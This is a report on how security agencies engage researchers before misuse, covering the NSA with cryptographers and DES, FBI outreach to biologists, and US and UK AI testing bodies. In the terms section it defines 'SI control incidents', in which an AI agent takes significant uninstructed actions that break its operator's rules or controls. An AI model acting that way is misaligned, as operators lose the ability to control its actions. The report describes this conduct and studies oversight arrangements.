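# Government security engagement with AI developers before any misuse incident

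## What early engagement between security agencies and researchers is for

Early engagement is contact between a security agency and the research community or company working on a technology, established before anyone has deliberately used that technology to do serious harm. The main American cases begin in the 1970s, when the National Security Agency and university cryptographers first had to deal with each other. The FBI took up the practice with biologists in the 2000s. Since 2023, agencies in the United States and Britain have built comparable ties with frontier AI developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

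Early engagement is meant to bring together knowledge that researchers and security agencies hold separately. Researchers know what a technology can do and roughly where it is heading, while security agencies know who has tried to acquire such technology and how. In 2000, for example, Australian researchers engineered a strain of mousepox virus and unintentionally made it more virulent. They could tell what they had made, but it was for an intelligence service to assess whether any hostile group had the skill or the wish to do the same with a human virus. Yet according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the people who judged the paper fit to publish were local science officials and the journal's editors.

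Security agencies and biologists knew little about each other. In *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article for the CIA's journal, Petro called relations between biologists and the national security world "nearly nonexistent" and admitted that the intelligence agencies had long struggled to keep biologists on their staff. A similar gap exists in AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that researchers at AI developers are often the first to notice a new capability, and it proposes that the US government regularly interview researchers at the top three to five companies, perhaps monthly.

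Five government bodies matter most here. The FBI is the main US federal investigative agency and also works on domestic counterterrorism and counterintelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact with the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government.

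CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is a small body. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the Associated Press' finding that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, so a company that talks to the center may reasonably wonder who else will learn what it says.

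### Terms

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Arms controllers first used "dual use" for civilian technology with military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* quotes the US government's definition for biology, under which the research must have a "legitimate scientific purpose" and could threaten public health or national security. Calling research dual-use implies nothing about anyone's intentions. Some methods for weakening a virus to make a live vaccine also have offensive uses, and a scientist can work on vaccines for an entire career without considering those uses.

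A misuse incident is an event in which a person deliberately uses a technology to cause or attempt serious harm. It differs from an "SI control incident", for which CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the executive branch's new term for AI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks its operator's rules or controls. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that one recommended step is to notify the government. An agency can therefore be in contact with a developer about several control incidents before any misuse incident occurs.

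In biology, too, whether engagement comes before misuse depends on how broadly the field is defined. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, were a misuse incident. When the FBI approached synthetic biologists some years later, it was early for their particular techniques but late for biology as a whole.

An informal channel is a working relationship in which people share information without a legal duty to do so. Cryptographers use one when they send their papers to the NSA before publication. The National Academies found that they did so often, though not always, and that many of them regarded it as good citizenship. The AI company xAI describes another in its safety framework, which says that on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" if the company decides the case warrants it. *Evaluating AI Providers'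 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 25% on sharing information with peers and governments, largely because of that "may". The criticism is fair if the framework is meant as a promise, but sharing through an informal channel is voluntary, and "may" describes that accurately.

### Where engagement shades into something else

The simplest way to distinguish early engagement from other government contact is by what happens when a researcher refuses. A regulator can impose a penalty, an agency that buys or funds research can spend its money elsewhere, and a criminal investigator can return with a warrant. Refusing early engagement should have no consequences. In practice, researchers cannot always tell which kind of contact they are dealing with.

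Regulation is the hardest to separate from early engagement, because good regulators spend most of their time helping. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US oversight of risky biology follow an "enforcement continuum", which starts with help in finding the cause of a problem and ends with fines. The model comes partly from Canada, whose biosafety regulator normally secures compliance through cooperation and uses penalties only when that fails. The paper also proposes letting laboratories report accidents and near misses without punishment, unless there was negligence or deliberate misconduct. Much of this looks like early engagement, but both sides know that the regulator giving the advice can also fine the laboratory.

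Procurement lets agencies influence research by paying for it. Petro describes how Washington in effect captured nuclear fission research while the field was young and only a handful of people had the expertise. The government supported the physicists' work, and in return they did it in secure surroundings under classification. The same approach was not available in biology, because tens of thousands of researchers in many countries already worked in the open. A 1985 presidential directive also limits what a funder can ask. It makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research, and says the agency should decide whether to classify before it awards the grant. A quiet request to hold back an unclassified result falls outside that system, and a scientist whose next grant depends on the same government may feel obliged to comply.

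Criminal investigation starts from a suspected offence and looks for the person responsible. The same agent can handle both investigation and outreach to scientists. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has at least one WMD Coordinator, an agent who handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters and keeps in contact with local scientists. Edward You, who ran the bureau's outreach to biologists from headquarters, told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (CTC) that the Coordinators would also lead the investigation after an attack. The agent a biologist meets at a campus talk may therefore later ask for her freezer records. Scientists had reason to worry about such requests after the anthrax letters. Schatz's *When the FBI Asks, Should Scientists Tell?* reported that the FBI was questioning academics about their use of anthrax while the Attorney General's office searched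 criminal, immigration and security databases for people who handled such material.

### What can pass through a channel

The most modest purpose of early engagement is to give people a named contact. Edward You's case for the Coordinators rests on a university or an amateur laboratory knowing a particular person at the FBI who already understands what its members do, so that they don't have to explain themselves to a switchboard in an emergency. Contacts also matter to outsiders who find something dangerous in an AI model. They have often struggled to report it, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists understaffing at developers and the lack of a clear place to send reports among the reasons.

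Early engagement also lets agencies and researchers share threat information, meaning what each knows about who might attack or misuse a technology, and how. Petro thought that intelligence officers could teach biologists how terrorist groups and foreign states acquire weapons, and could give unclassified data on dangerous agents to people developing countermeasures. In return, he hoped to hear about foreign researchers who made odd requests for materials or know-how. AI developers have more of this information than biologists did, because they can observe attempts at misuse on their own systems. In 2023, leading companies told the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments, including on attempts to get around safeguards (the training, filters and account controls that keep a model from helping with harmful requests). That wording,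 reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)*, leaves companies plenty of room to decide how much to share.

Most warnings about new capabilities go from researchers to the agency. Edward You credited scientists with flagging gene editing as a possible concern more than two years before he spoke to CTC, and argued that officials could not have forecast the field by themselves. Such a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, which is partly why Petro insisted that officers assigned to this work have a strong background in biology.

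Access for testing is more specific to AI. Anyone can examine a biologist's published method, but a new model sits on its developer's servers, so a government that wants to learn what it can do before release needs the developer to grant access. Pre-release testing now depends largely on agreements between developers and bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI.

The most demanding request an agency can make through a channel is to withhold or delay work, since scientists depend on publication for their careers and companies on products for their income. Such requests have worked, sometimes without much pressure. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists working on fission voluntarily stopped publishing for fear of helping a German bomb. A committee set up in 1940 later secured the cooperation of American journals. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences removed a chapter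 from a study of agricultural bioterrorism after its authors and the Department of Agriculture agreed that it would be too useful to the wrong people. Both examples come from Petro, who was arguing for collaboration. The NSA's prepublication review of cryptographers' papers is a standing version of the same request.

### Four questions to put to every case

Contact is easy to count and proves little. An agency can hold a hundred friendly meetings and learn nothing. These four questions ask for more:

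1. Did each side know whom to call? You said of his first meetings with biologists, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*, that the point was whether people who saw something suspicious would "even know who to contact". This is the easiest of the four to check. Snyder and colleagues found that American laboratories still had no central contact point for questions about biosafety and biosecurity rules.

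2. Did warnings arrive earlier than they otherwise would have? A channel can exist on paper and fail here. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US advisory committee, had a charter that made it an on-call adviser on difficult experiments. Officials brought it only a handful, Snyder and colleagues report, and each time the work was finished and the results were waiting for publication. After a public dispute over two influenza papers in 2012, the advisory role disappeared from the charter.

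3. Did practice change? Somebody should have done something differently because of what came through the channel: a laboratory that screens its orders, a company that adds a filter, an agency that stops worrying about the wrong thing. The difficulty is in showing that the change would not have come anyway.

4. Was the response to trouble faster? You told CTC that where a crime was possible, the partnership had brought "very rapid reporting". He gave no dates. Good evidence would consist of dates, for the discovery, the call and the first action, together with some idea of how long these things took before.

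### Why success is hard to measure

A prevented incident leaves no trace, so it is hard to tell whether outreach has worked. When CTC asked You whether any leads had come out of amateur biology laboratories, he answered that there had been "no identified threats". That would be true whether the outreach had put off everyone with bad intentions, nobody had tried to cause harm, or somebody had tried and gone unnoticed. The second explanation is quite plausible, given that You himself described the amateurs' capabilities as limited.

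When misuse incidents are rare, a period without one is almost no evidence for or against the value of a channel between security agencies and researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has a 1% chance of an incident in any year, and that a good channel would halve it. The chance of ten years without an incident is then about 90% with no channel (0.99^10) and about 95% with a good one. Someone who initially gave the channel a 50% chance of working would raise that to only about 51% after ten such years.

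Most of what is on record also comes from participants. Edward You is the best witness to the FBI's work with biologists, but he was also one of its chief architects. That is no reason to disbelieve him, but his account leaves out any failures he never heard about. Researchers who ignored the FBI's invitation seldom give interviews about it. The outside accounts are more mixed. Wolinsky (2016), in *The FBI and biohackers*, reported some success in the United States and continued suspicion among European biohackers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), Thomas Fingar of Stanford acknowledged that relations between researchers and the security agencies had at times been fraught. These accounts describe trust, which probably helps, but they don't show whether engagement led to fewer attacks or earlier warnings.

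There is also no comparison group. No agency has ever engaged with only half of a field, and comparisons between fields reveal little because fields differ in so many other ways. The National Academies suggested that the cryptographers' arrangement with the NSA worked relatively well partly because there were so few papers to read. The leading journal published about 20 a year, while the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals published 6,000. If cryptography did better than biology on all four questions, either the channel with the NSA or the smaller number of papers might be the reason.

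The best test of a channel between security agencies and researchers is an incident. When Motherboard reported on the FBI's ties with biohackers, an interviewee named Palmer pointed out that no "triggering event", such as an outbreak of illness with biologists under suspicion, had yet tested those ties. AI has already had several kinds of incidents, so in principle there is more to learn from. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the lessons are "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all", and CAISI, which might have made some of them public, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

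## The National Security Agency, IBM and academic cryptographers, 1974–1982

In the 1970s IBM and a few dozen academics scattered across universities were doing serious work on cryptography, the making of ciphers, outside the NSA. IBM's cipher was on its way to becoming a federal standard. The agency was poorly prepared for both groups. For decades most of its senior officials had argued that any public discussion of cryptography only put foreign governments on their guard, and NSA's *No Such Agency* recalls a joke from those years that the initials stood for "Never Say Anything".

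### IBM's cipher

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the traffic between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. A team at two IBM sites built a cipher to prevent this, and one of its members described the work in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

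The National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) wanted a single cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It planned to publish the whole design, so that security would depend only on keeping the key secret. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, Ruth Davis, who ran the NBS computing institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates and then advertised for submissions in May 1973. A second advertisement in August 1974 brought in IBM's cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had decided early on not to enter its own cipher. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," explained Dickie George, who had worked on the agency's evaluation, in a 2011 talk covered in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret*.

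DES enciphers 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with some of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Then the halves swap places. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. Without them, an attacker could find the key by solving a set of simultaneous equations, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the numbers in those tables.

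Participants disagree about who chose the numbers in the S-boxes. Walter Tuchman of IBM told an NBS workshop in September 1976 that the published cipher was precisely what IBM had submitted, according to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977). According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. Yet in 2011 George said, "We had to change the S-boxes," and the abstract of the same talk, *NSA's Role in the Development of DES* (George, 2011), describes the agency working with IBM to modify the algorithm after IBM submitted it. An encyclopedia article, *Data encryption standard*, quotes another IBM designer, Alan Konheim, as saying that IBM sent the S-boxes to Washington and they "came back and were all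 different". That quotation is second-hand, but it agrees with George's account. George also admitted that the notes of the NSA's own teams did not all match. The agency probably changed something. There is much better evidence on whether the change weakened DES.

### The attack that IBM kept secret

By 1974 IBM's designers knew of an unpublished way to attack ciphers. They called it the T attack, and cryptographers now call it differential cryptanalysis. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the cipher except the key and can get messages of his choosing enciphered.

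If he tries to follow one message through DES he is soon lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. So he takes two messages and follows the difference between them. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Both messages meet the same key bits, and these cancel out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing any of the key. He can't be certain what difference will come out, but he can calculate the probability of each one. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences. If the pairs were spread evenly, each output difference would occur twice. In the first S-box of DES, however, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs,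 so an attacker who predicts it will be right a quarter of the time. He combines likely steps of this kind through the rounds and multiplies their probabilities. He then gets enough pairs enciphered that one should follow the predicted path, and from that pair he can start to deduce the key.

In 1994 Coppersmith published the rules that IBM had used to defend against this attack. One rule limited an attacker's chance of predicting an S-box's output difference by requiring that, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 input pairs share an output difference. Another required that two inputs differing in a single bit give outputs differing in at least two, so that a small difference would spread. The wiring between rounds then sent the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round. An attacker had to predict the output differences of many S-boxes, and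 each additional prediction reduced the chance of success.

The best path left to an attacker involved three neighbouring S-boxes in every other round. IBM had a special rule to make this path as unlikely as possible, and reduced its probability to 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234, for each round in which the three boxes came into play. An attacker can use shortcuts for some of the 16 rounds, but the path must still hold through 12, six of which involve the three boxes, and the probability of that is about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack and began working on it in 1988, put the number of chosen messages needed to break DES at the same 1.6 × 10^14. The victim's own machine would have to encipher all of these messages, more than 10^15 bytes, so Coppersmith reasonably called the attack infeasible.

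DES was less well protected against linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui found shortly before Coppersmith wrote. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. One of IBM's design rules happened to help against it. A stricter version would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had not used one.

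Coppersmith was defending his own work, but the S-boxes have been public since the 1970s, and anyone can test them against his rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford and his colleagues had already worked out several of the rules in 1976 by examining the S-boxes. A designer could in theory have satisfied every rule on the list and still hidden a weakness, but the known rules all make the cipher stronger.

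IBM did not disclose any of this because publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith wrote that, after discussions with the NSA, it was decided that disclosure would reduce the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. Tuchman said at the 1976 workshop that when IBM sought approval to export the cipher, it found that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and the NSA asked it not to reveal them. IBM was therefore discussing secrecy with the government while it needed the government's permission to sell abroad. That would have made the request hard to refuse, although nobody has reported a threat and IBM may well have agreed with the request.

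The method, which a commercial team had discovered for itself, stayed secret for about 16 years, until Sean Murphy published it in 1990.

### What eight bits of key are worth

The NSA's influence on the length of the key is harder to defend. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The published standard accepts a 64-bit key but uses eight of those bits only to check for errors, which leaves 56 for encryption. According to the Senate summary, the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Hellman went further at the workshop, saying he had information that the NSA had set the key size.

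The simplest attack on any cipher is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work and eight extra bits multiply it by 2^8, or 256. Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, costed a machine for doing this to DES. It would have cost $20 million and taken roughly a day, as O'Reilly's *Breaking DES* summarises the estimate. The machine under discussion at the workshop had a million special chips. If each chip tries a million keys a second, the whole machine tries 10^12, and the times come out as follows:

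| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | just under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

On average the machine would find the key in half the time shown. The workshop concluded that 48 bits were too few for most purposes and that 56 were adequate for business "at present". John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that planned to use DES for large money transfers, pointed out that people who typed their keys in ordinary printable characters were effectively using only about 48 bits.

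Most of the argument was about the price of the machine. Tuchman thought it would cost IBM around $200 million, ten times Hellman's figure, and that nobody would build it. An earlier workshop at the National Bureau of Standards had produced an estimate of $72 million, for a machine that would be ready in 1990. A tenfold difference in cost is equivalent to only about 3.3 bits of key length. Hellman also expected the cost of computing to fall tenfold every five years. On that assumption, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates were five years apart, and the eight bits used for error checking would have added another 12 years of protection. Forecasts presented at the bureau's first workshop were for even faster progress, with logic chips going from about 3,000 gates in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981.

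There were practical reasons to keep the key short. An NBS official reported that Motorola expected making the chip 10% more complex would delay production by about two years, and that Collins Radio could not make its high-speed chip with a longer key. Hellman saw no technical difficulty with a longer key, but he conceded that DES was probably the best standard available at the time.

The Senate committee found that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES was safe for at least five to ten years. They were probably right, and so was Hellman, because the standard stayed in use for much longer than that. George said the evaluators never expected DES to last so long, so they made no provision for lengthening the key. In the foreword to a book on cracking DES, Diffie (1998) regarded the standard as plainly insecure but expected people to keep using it for decades because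 they had spent so much on the equipment.

The record largely clears the NSA of planting a trap door (a hidden weakness that only it could use), but the suspicion about the key remains. An intelligence agency could afford a $20 million machine, though most thieves could not. In the agency's favour, it recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if it thought Soviet intelligence could soon afford such a machine too.

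### What secrecy did to trust in DES

At the 1976 workshop, nobody outside IBM and the government could know that the S-boxes were sound. Scantlin complained that his company knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works", and said his staff grew more uneasy the more they studied it. Another participant had looked for weaknesses in the S-boxes and found none, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. Whitfield Diffie asked how a federal standard could rest on classified design principles. The same question applies to the classified threshold by which the NSA's director has judged AI models since June 2026. When Hellman asked whether IBM's attempts to break its own cipher were all classified, Tuchman said they were.

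Several critics wanted NBS to fill the S-boxes at random so that nobody could have rigged them. They were competent and well-meaning, but the secrecy about the design had led them to argue for a change that would almost certainly have weakened DES, since random tables would be unlikely to satisfy IBM's rules. Robert Morris of Bell Labs guessed this at the time, saying that well-designed tables must be better than random ones, though he too was shocked at the reluctance to explain the design. Most of those present accepted Tuchman's assurance that the structure was there to add strength, and the workshop backed adoption.

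The Senate committee's inquiry could settle only part of this. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere and reviewed more than 200 pages of papers. But the full study was classified, and the public summary was a few pages of conclusions with almost no evidence. It gave people who had distrusted the NSA in 1976 little reason to change their minds in 1978. The S-boxes were shown to have been strong all along only after people with no connection to the agency rediscovered differential cryptanalysis.

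### Letters, patents and grants

The academics were not seeking export licences or selling products, and at first the NSA had no agreed way of talking to them. It tried to reach them through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. In 1975 the question arose whether only the NSA could legally fund work on cryptography. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, wrote that the NSA itself claimed this and tried to stop the NSF's grants. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an account written for the National Academies, traced the question to an inquiry from a researcher with an NSF grant. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. In May 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF, which agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment but said it would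 not accept objections without reasons.

That July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell with several important papers on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be breaking the arms export laws, whose rules treated even unclassified technical data about cipher machines as munitions. Meyer was an IEEE member and gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

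The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, but Stanford's lawyers told one graduate student that the university might not pay to defend him as it would a professor, so his adviser presented the paper instead. The Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted entirely on his own. His letter had no official authority, but it changed how academics behaved because the rules were so vague that nobody could be sure he was wrong. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to restrain private researchers' ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional, but the memorandum was internal and not binding.

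George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. About six months later he received a secrecy order, which the National Research Council attributes to the NSA. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described his invention to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders in 1978 after public protests.

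The dispute over grants peaked in July and August 1980, when the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher. The NSA had reviewed both proposals and thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that the two men seek NSA funding instead. The choice of funder mattered because, according to the National Research Council, whoever paid for the research could also subject the proposals to secrecy review. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

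The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December with a new condition that he report any results that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording and called it unnecessary, since MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment. The two sides agreed on different language, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. The delay came from trying to write into a contract an arrangement that had been working informally at MIT the whole time.

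### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman wanted a more regular arrangement. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the NSF. Its nine members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. None of them sought a security clearance for the work, so most had to judge the need for secrecy without seeing classified information. They agreed to accept that need as a working hypothesis.

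The NSA asked for a law. Under its proposals, publishing certain cryptographic work without its permission would have been a crime if the work was "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group turned this down, partly because it could not tell how great the need was and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. It recommended a trial of one instead:

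1. The NSA invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
2. It returns them promptly, with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explains its reasons as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal are free to ignore the result, or to stay out altogether.

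The government would pick all five reviewers, so the appeal was hardly independent. But authors had little need of an independent appeal, because they could publish anyway.

Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He also thought civilians needed strong encryption to protect medical and credit records. He did not object to showing the NSA his work. In The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography*, broadcast in April 1982, he said he would send the agency his papers anyway, and that it could "simply get on our mailing list".

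Davida's alternative, a mailing list, deserves more attention than it got. It would have given the NSA the same papers at the same time, but not a recognised right to ask for changes, which was what he opposed.

### Did voluntary review work?

Schwartz, who had by then left the NSA, said on the same programme that researchers had submitted 35 papers in the roughly six months since the scheme formally began. He said the NSA had held up none of them and authors had agreed to minor changes in a few. Later in 1982 Wallerstein put the total at about 46. He wrote that the NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and that everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. In 1996 the National Research Council, which dated the scheme's start to 1980, found that it was still running, that the NSA had made "only a few requests for changes", and that there was no sign of lasting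 damage to academic research.

Pierce nevertheless declared in 1984 that the scheme "has failed". He relied on James Bamford's book about the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, which described researchers as having "all but officially ignored" it. That is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers in the scheme's early days, a substantial share for a field that, according to Wallerstein, published fewer than 100 a year. Bamford's book came out in 1982, when there was little evidence to judge by, and Pierce was arguing for a new law, which a working voluntary scheme would have made less urgent.

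He had a better point about what the NSA wanted. The agency wanted uniform review, which a voluntary scheme could never provide. It complained to the National Academies that journals saw the papers as soon as it did. It particularly feared a "blockbuster", a paper so far ahead of existing knowledge that publishing it once would do serious damage. A review that catches most papers is of limited use against that danger, because whoever writes the blockbuster may dislike the scheme or never have heard of it.

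The arrangement may also not have been entirely voluntary. Pierce, again following Bamford, reported that the NSA had threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers did not cooperate. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, was telling scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it. A researcher could refuse without penalty, but if enough refused, the government might pass a law that bound them all. At least one researcher turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his work.

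Most of the evidence on what the reviews achieved comes from the government. Nobody has said publicly what was in the two troublesome papers, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes protected anything. The NSA wrote a history of the dispute in 1996 and kept it classified for years. In LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls it newly unclassified.

### What the two channels achieved

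Of the four questions set out earlier, the academics gained most on whom to call. IBM had dealt directly with the NSA while DES was still in development. In 1977, an academic who wondered whether a paper was dangerous had only Meyer's letter for guidance. Five years later, academics had a place to send such papers and a promise of a reasoned reply. Schwartz thought this was the main benefit for researchers, who had no other way to find out whether their work touched on something secret.

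About 16 years before differential cryptanalysis appeared in print, the NSA learned through IBM that a commercial team had found the method. The academic scheme gave the agency advance notice only from a paper's submission to its publication, when journal referees were also reading it.

IBM changed more than the academics did. It accepted a shorter key and kept a major discovery secret. It is uncertain how much the NSA improved the S-boxes, because IBM's team said it had found the design rules on its own. The known effect on academic papers was slight, and the government made the bigger changes. The NSA asked for a criminal law but settled for a voluntary scheme, and it began funding unclassified research, making its first award in the 1982 budget year. It also learned from people it had once hoped to keep quiet. George said in 2011 that the agency had "benefitted greatly" from outsiders'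 attempts to break DES.

There is no evidence on whether the response to trouble was faster. No one is known to have misused a published paper on cryptography in these years, and Schwartz doubted that anyone could tell, because "you really don't know who's reading what".

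## The FBI and amateur and student biologists since 2004

When the FBI began reaching out to amateur biologists in 2009, many of them associated the bureau with the case of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, and a founder of the Critical Art Ensemble, a group that made work about biotechnology. In May 2004, Kurtz called 911 after finding that his wife had died in her sleep. *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists* (Lempinen, 2011) reports that the paramedics noticed laboratory equipment, bacterial cultures and books on biological warfare, and that agents in protective suits soon surrounded the house. A photo caption in The Buffalo News' *Federal judge dismisses mail and wire fraud charges against SUNY Prof* identifies the agents collecting evidence there as the FBI's Hazardous Materials Response Unit.

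The bacteria were harmless, but in June prosecutors charged Kurtz with two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud. According to the College Art Association's notice *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008), the charges concerned $256 worth of bacteria that Kurtz had obtained from a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh for an exhibition. On April 21, 2008, a federal judge dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". As eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008) explains, this meant that Kurtz would have committed no crime even if everything the government alleged were true. The Justice Department did not appeal.

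An agent who already knew the local artists and biologists might have recognised Kurtz's equipment for what it was. But familiarity with home laboratories would not have stopped the prosecution from dragging on for years after everyone knew that the bacteria were harmless. In a letter to The Scientist (*Mail*), Dvorkin argued that scientists would be right to keep their distance until the FBI changed the policies and procedures behind the case, and that better public relations were no substitute. His criticism was fair. The outreach that followed did much to acquaint agents and biologists with each other, but it did not directly address how prosecutors would treat a similar case.

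People still remembered the case in May 2009, three months before the FBI's first conference with amateur biologists. In *The Worry of Biohacking*, Zimmer (2009) complained that a newspaper article on the dangers of home biology had left out the one person the authorities had arrested and charged.

Professional scientists were wary too. Kavita Berger of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and her colleagues had polled researchers a few years before Lempinen wrote. About a third were comfortable sharing details of their work with federal agents. Only 6% thought it appropriate for an agent to ask them about a foreign colleague, and even fewer thought it appropriate to ask about an American one. These views were awkward for the FBI, which was about to ask biologists to look out for suspicious behaviour among their colleagues.

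### The Coordinators

In July 2006 the FBI combined its work on weapons of mass destruction, which had been spread over several divisions, in a single WMD Directorate. It relied on the WMD Coordinators to do much of that work locally, including training police and emergency crews. Few agents could be experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Edward You told CTC that coordinators therefore made the first contact and called headquarters when they needed a specialist.

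The network was weaker than its size suggests. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator Program* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2009) drew on interviews with more than 80 FBI officials and employees and found that many Coordinators could not identify the main threats in their own area. When headquarters asked each office for its top ten threats in June 2008, some Coordinators reused old assessments and others asked their counterparts elsewhere for help. The FBI had no written qualifications for the job. Only 21 of the 56 offices had assigned a particular intelligence analyst to work with the Coordinator, and 30 had issued no intelligence reports on weapons of mass destruction in the period under review.

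A biologist with a warning therefore had somebody to call, but that person might have had no analyst to pass it to. The FBI seems to have dealt with part of the problem. In *FBI vs. WMD, Part II*, an interview from February 2012, You said that Coordinators had their own career path and went through extensive training and certification. That would address the auditors' complaint about qualifications, but not the one about analysts.

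### Edward You's introductions

Edward You had a graduate degree in biochemistry and molecular biology, and had researched gene therapy at a university and later cancer at the drug company Amgen. He applied to the FBI because of the September 11, 2001 attacks and worked on counterterrorism cases in Los Angeles for four years. In about 2009 he moved to the WMD Directorate at headquarters. He called himself "a glorified matchmaker" in his interview with Issues in Science and Technology. As a former scientist, he could win scientists over and then pass them on to the agent in their own city.

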